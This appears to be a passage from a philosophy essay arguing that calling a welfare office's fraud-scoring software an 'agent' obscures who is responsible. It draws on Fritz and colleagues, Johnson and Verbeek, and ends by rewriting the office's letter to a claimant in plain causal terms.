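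The defence also relies only on influence, so it is unclear what the word "agency" adds. Fritz and colleagues recommend reserving "agent" for humans and calling software a "factor" or a "cause". They list eight candidates for responsibility when a machine-learning system does harm, including its users, their managers, the software engineers, the people who supplied the training data and the system itself. They consider Johnson's triadic agency almost right but "misleading", because it uses one word for people who intend something, machines that cause something and the combination of the two. They object more strongly to the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's view that moral agency emerges from people and technology together, because they think it makes it difficult to hold any individual responsible.

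Their own vocabulary isn't perfect. They also suggest "actor" for software, which hardly sounds less human than "agent". Reserving agency for humans would also exclude animals and organisations, and would settle the question about future AI systems by definition. But their main point holds for the systems that Peeters mostly discusses, as we can see by rewriting his three grounds without the word:

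| With "agency" | Without it |
|---|---|
| The algorithm has agency because it has a built-in purpose | The office uses software that a firm designed to find fraud |
| The algorithm has agency because it excludes humans | The software stops payments before any official sees the claim |
| The algorithm has agency because it steers officials | The score makes officials more likely to suspend payments |

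The versions without "agency" are more informative because they specify whose purpose the software serves, what kind of human review is missing and what effect someone would have to measure. They also don't imply that a fraud score has goals of its own.

A supporter could object that "influence" suggests one separate thing pushing another, when the software, the form and the staff produce the decision together. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents Without Agency*, likewise reject the assumption that agency belongs purely to an individual. This is a good reason to describe the whole arrangement, but it counts against attributing agency to the algorithm, which is only one part of it.

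The word "agent" is more useful for a system like the repayment negotiator, which changes its methods to reach a goal, though it is still best to say whose agent it is. Officials who think of the system as an agent have a reason to check whether it misleads claimants, which they might not expect an elaborate calculator to do.

The office could write the cleaner's letter without using either word. It could tell her that its fraud model scored her claim 82, that the head of the office had chosen to flag any claim scoring 70 or more, and that an official had read her employer's letter and still suspended the payment. It could then give the official's reasons and name the person who will hear her complaint.
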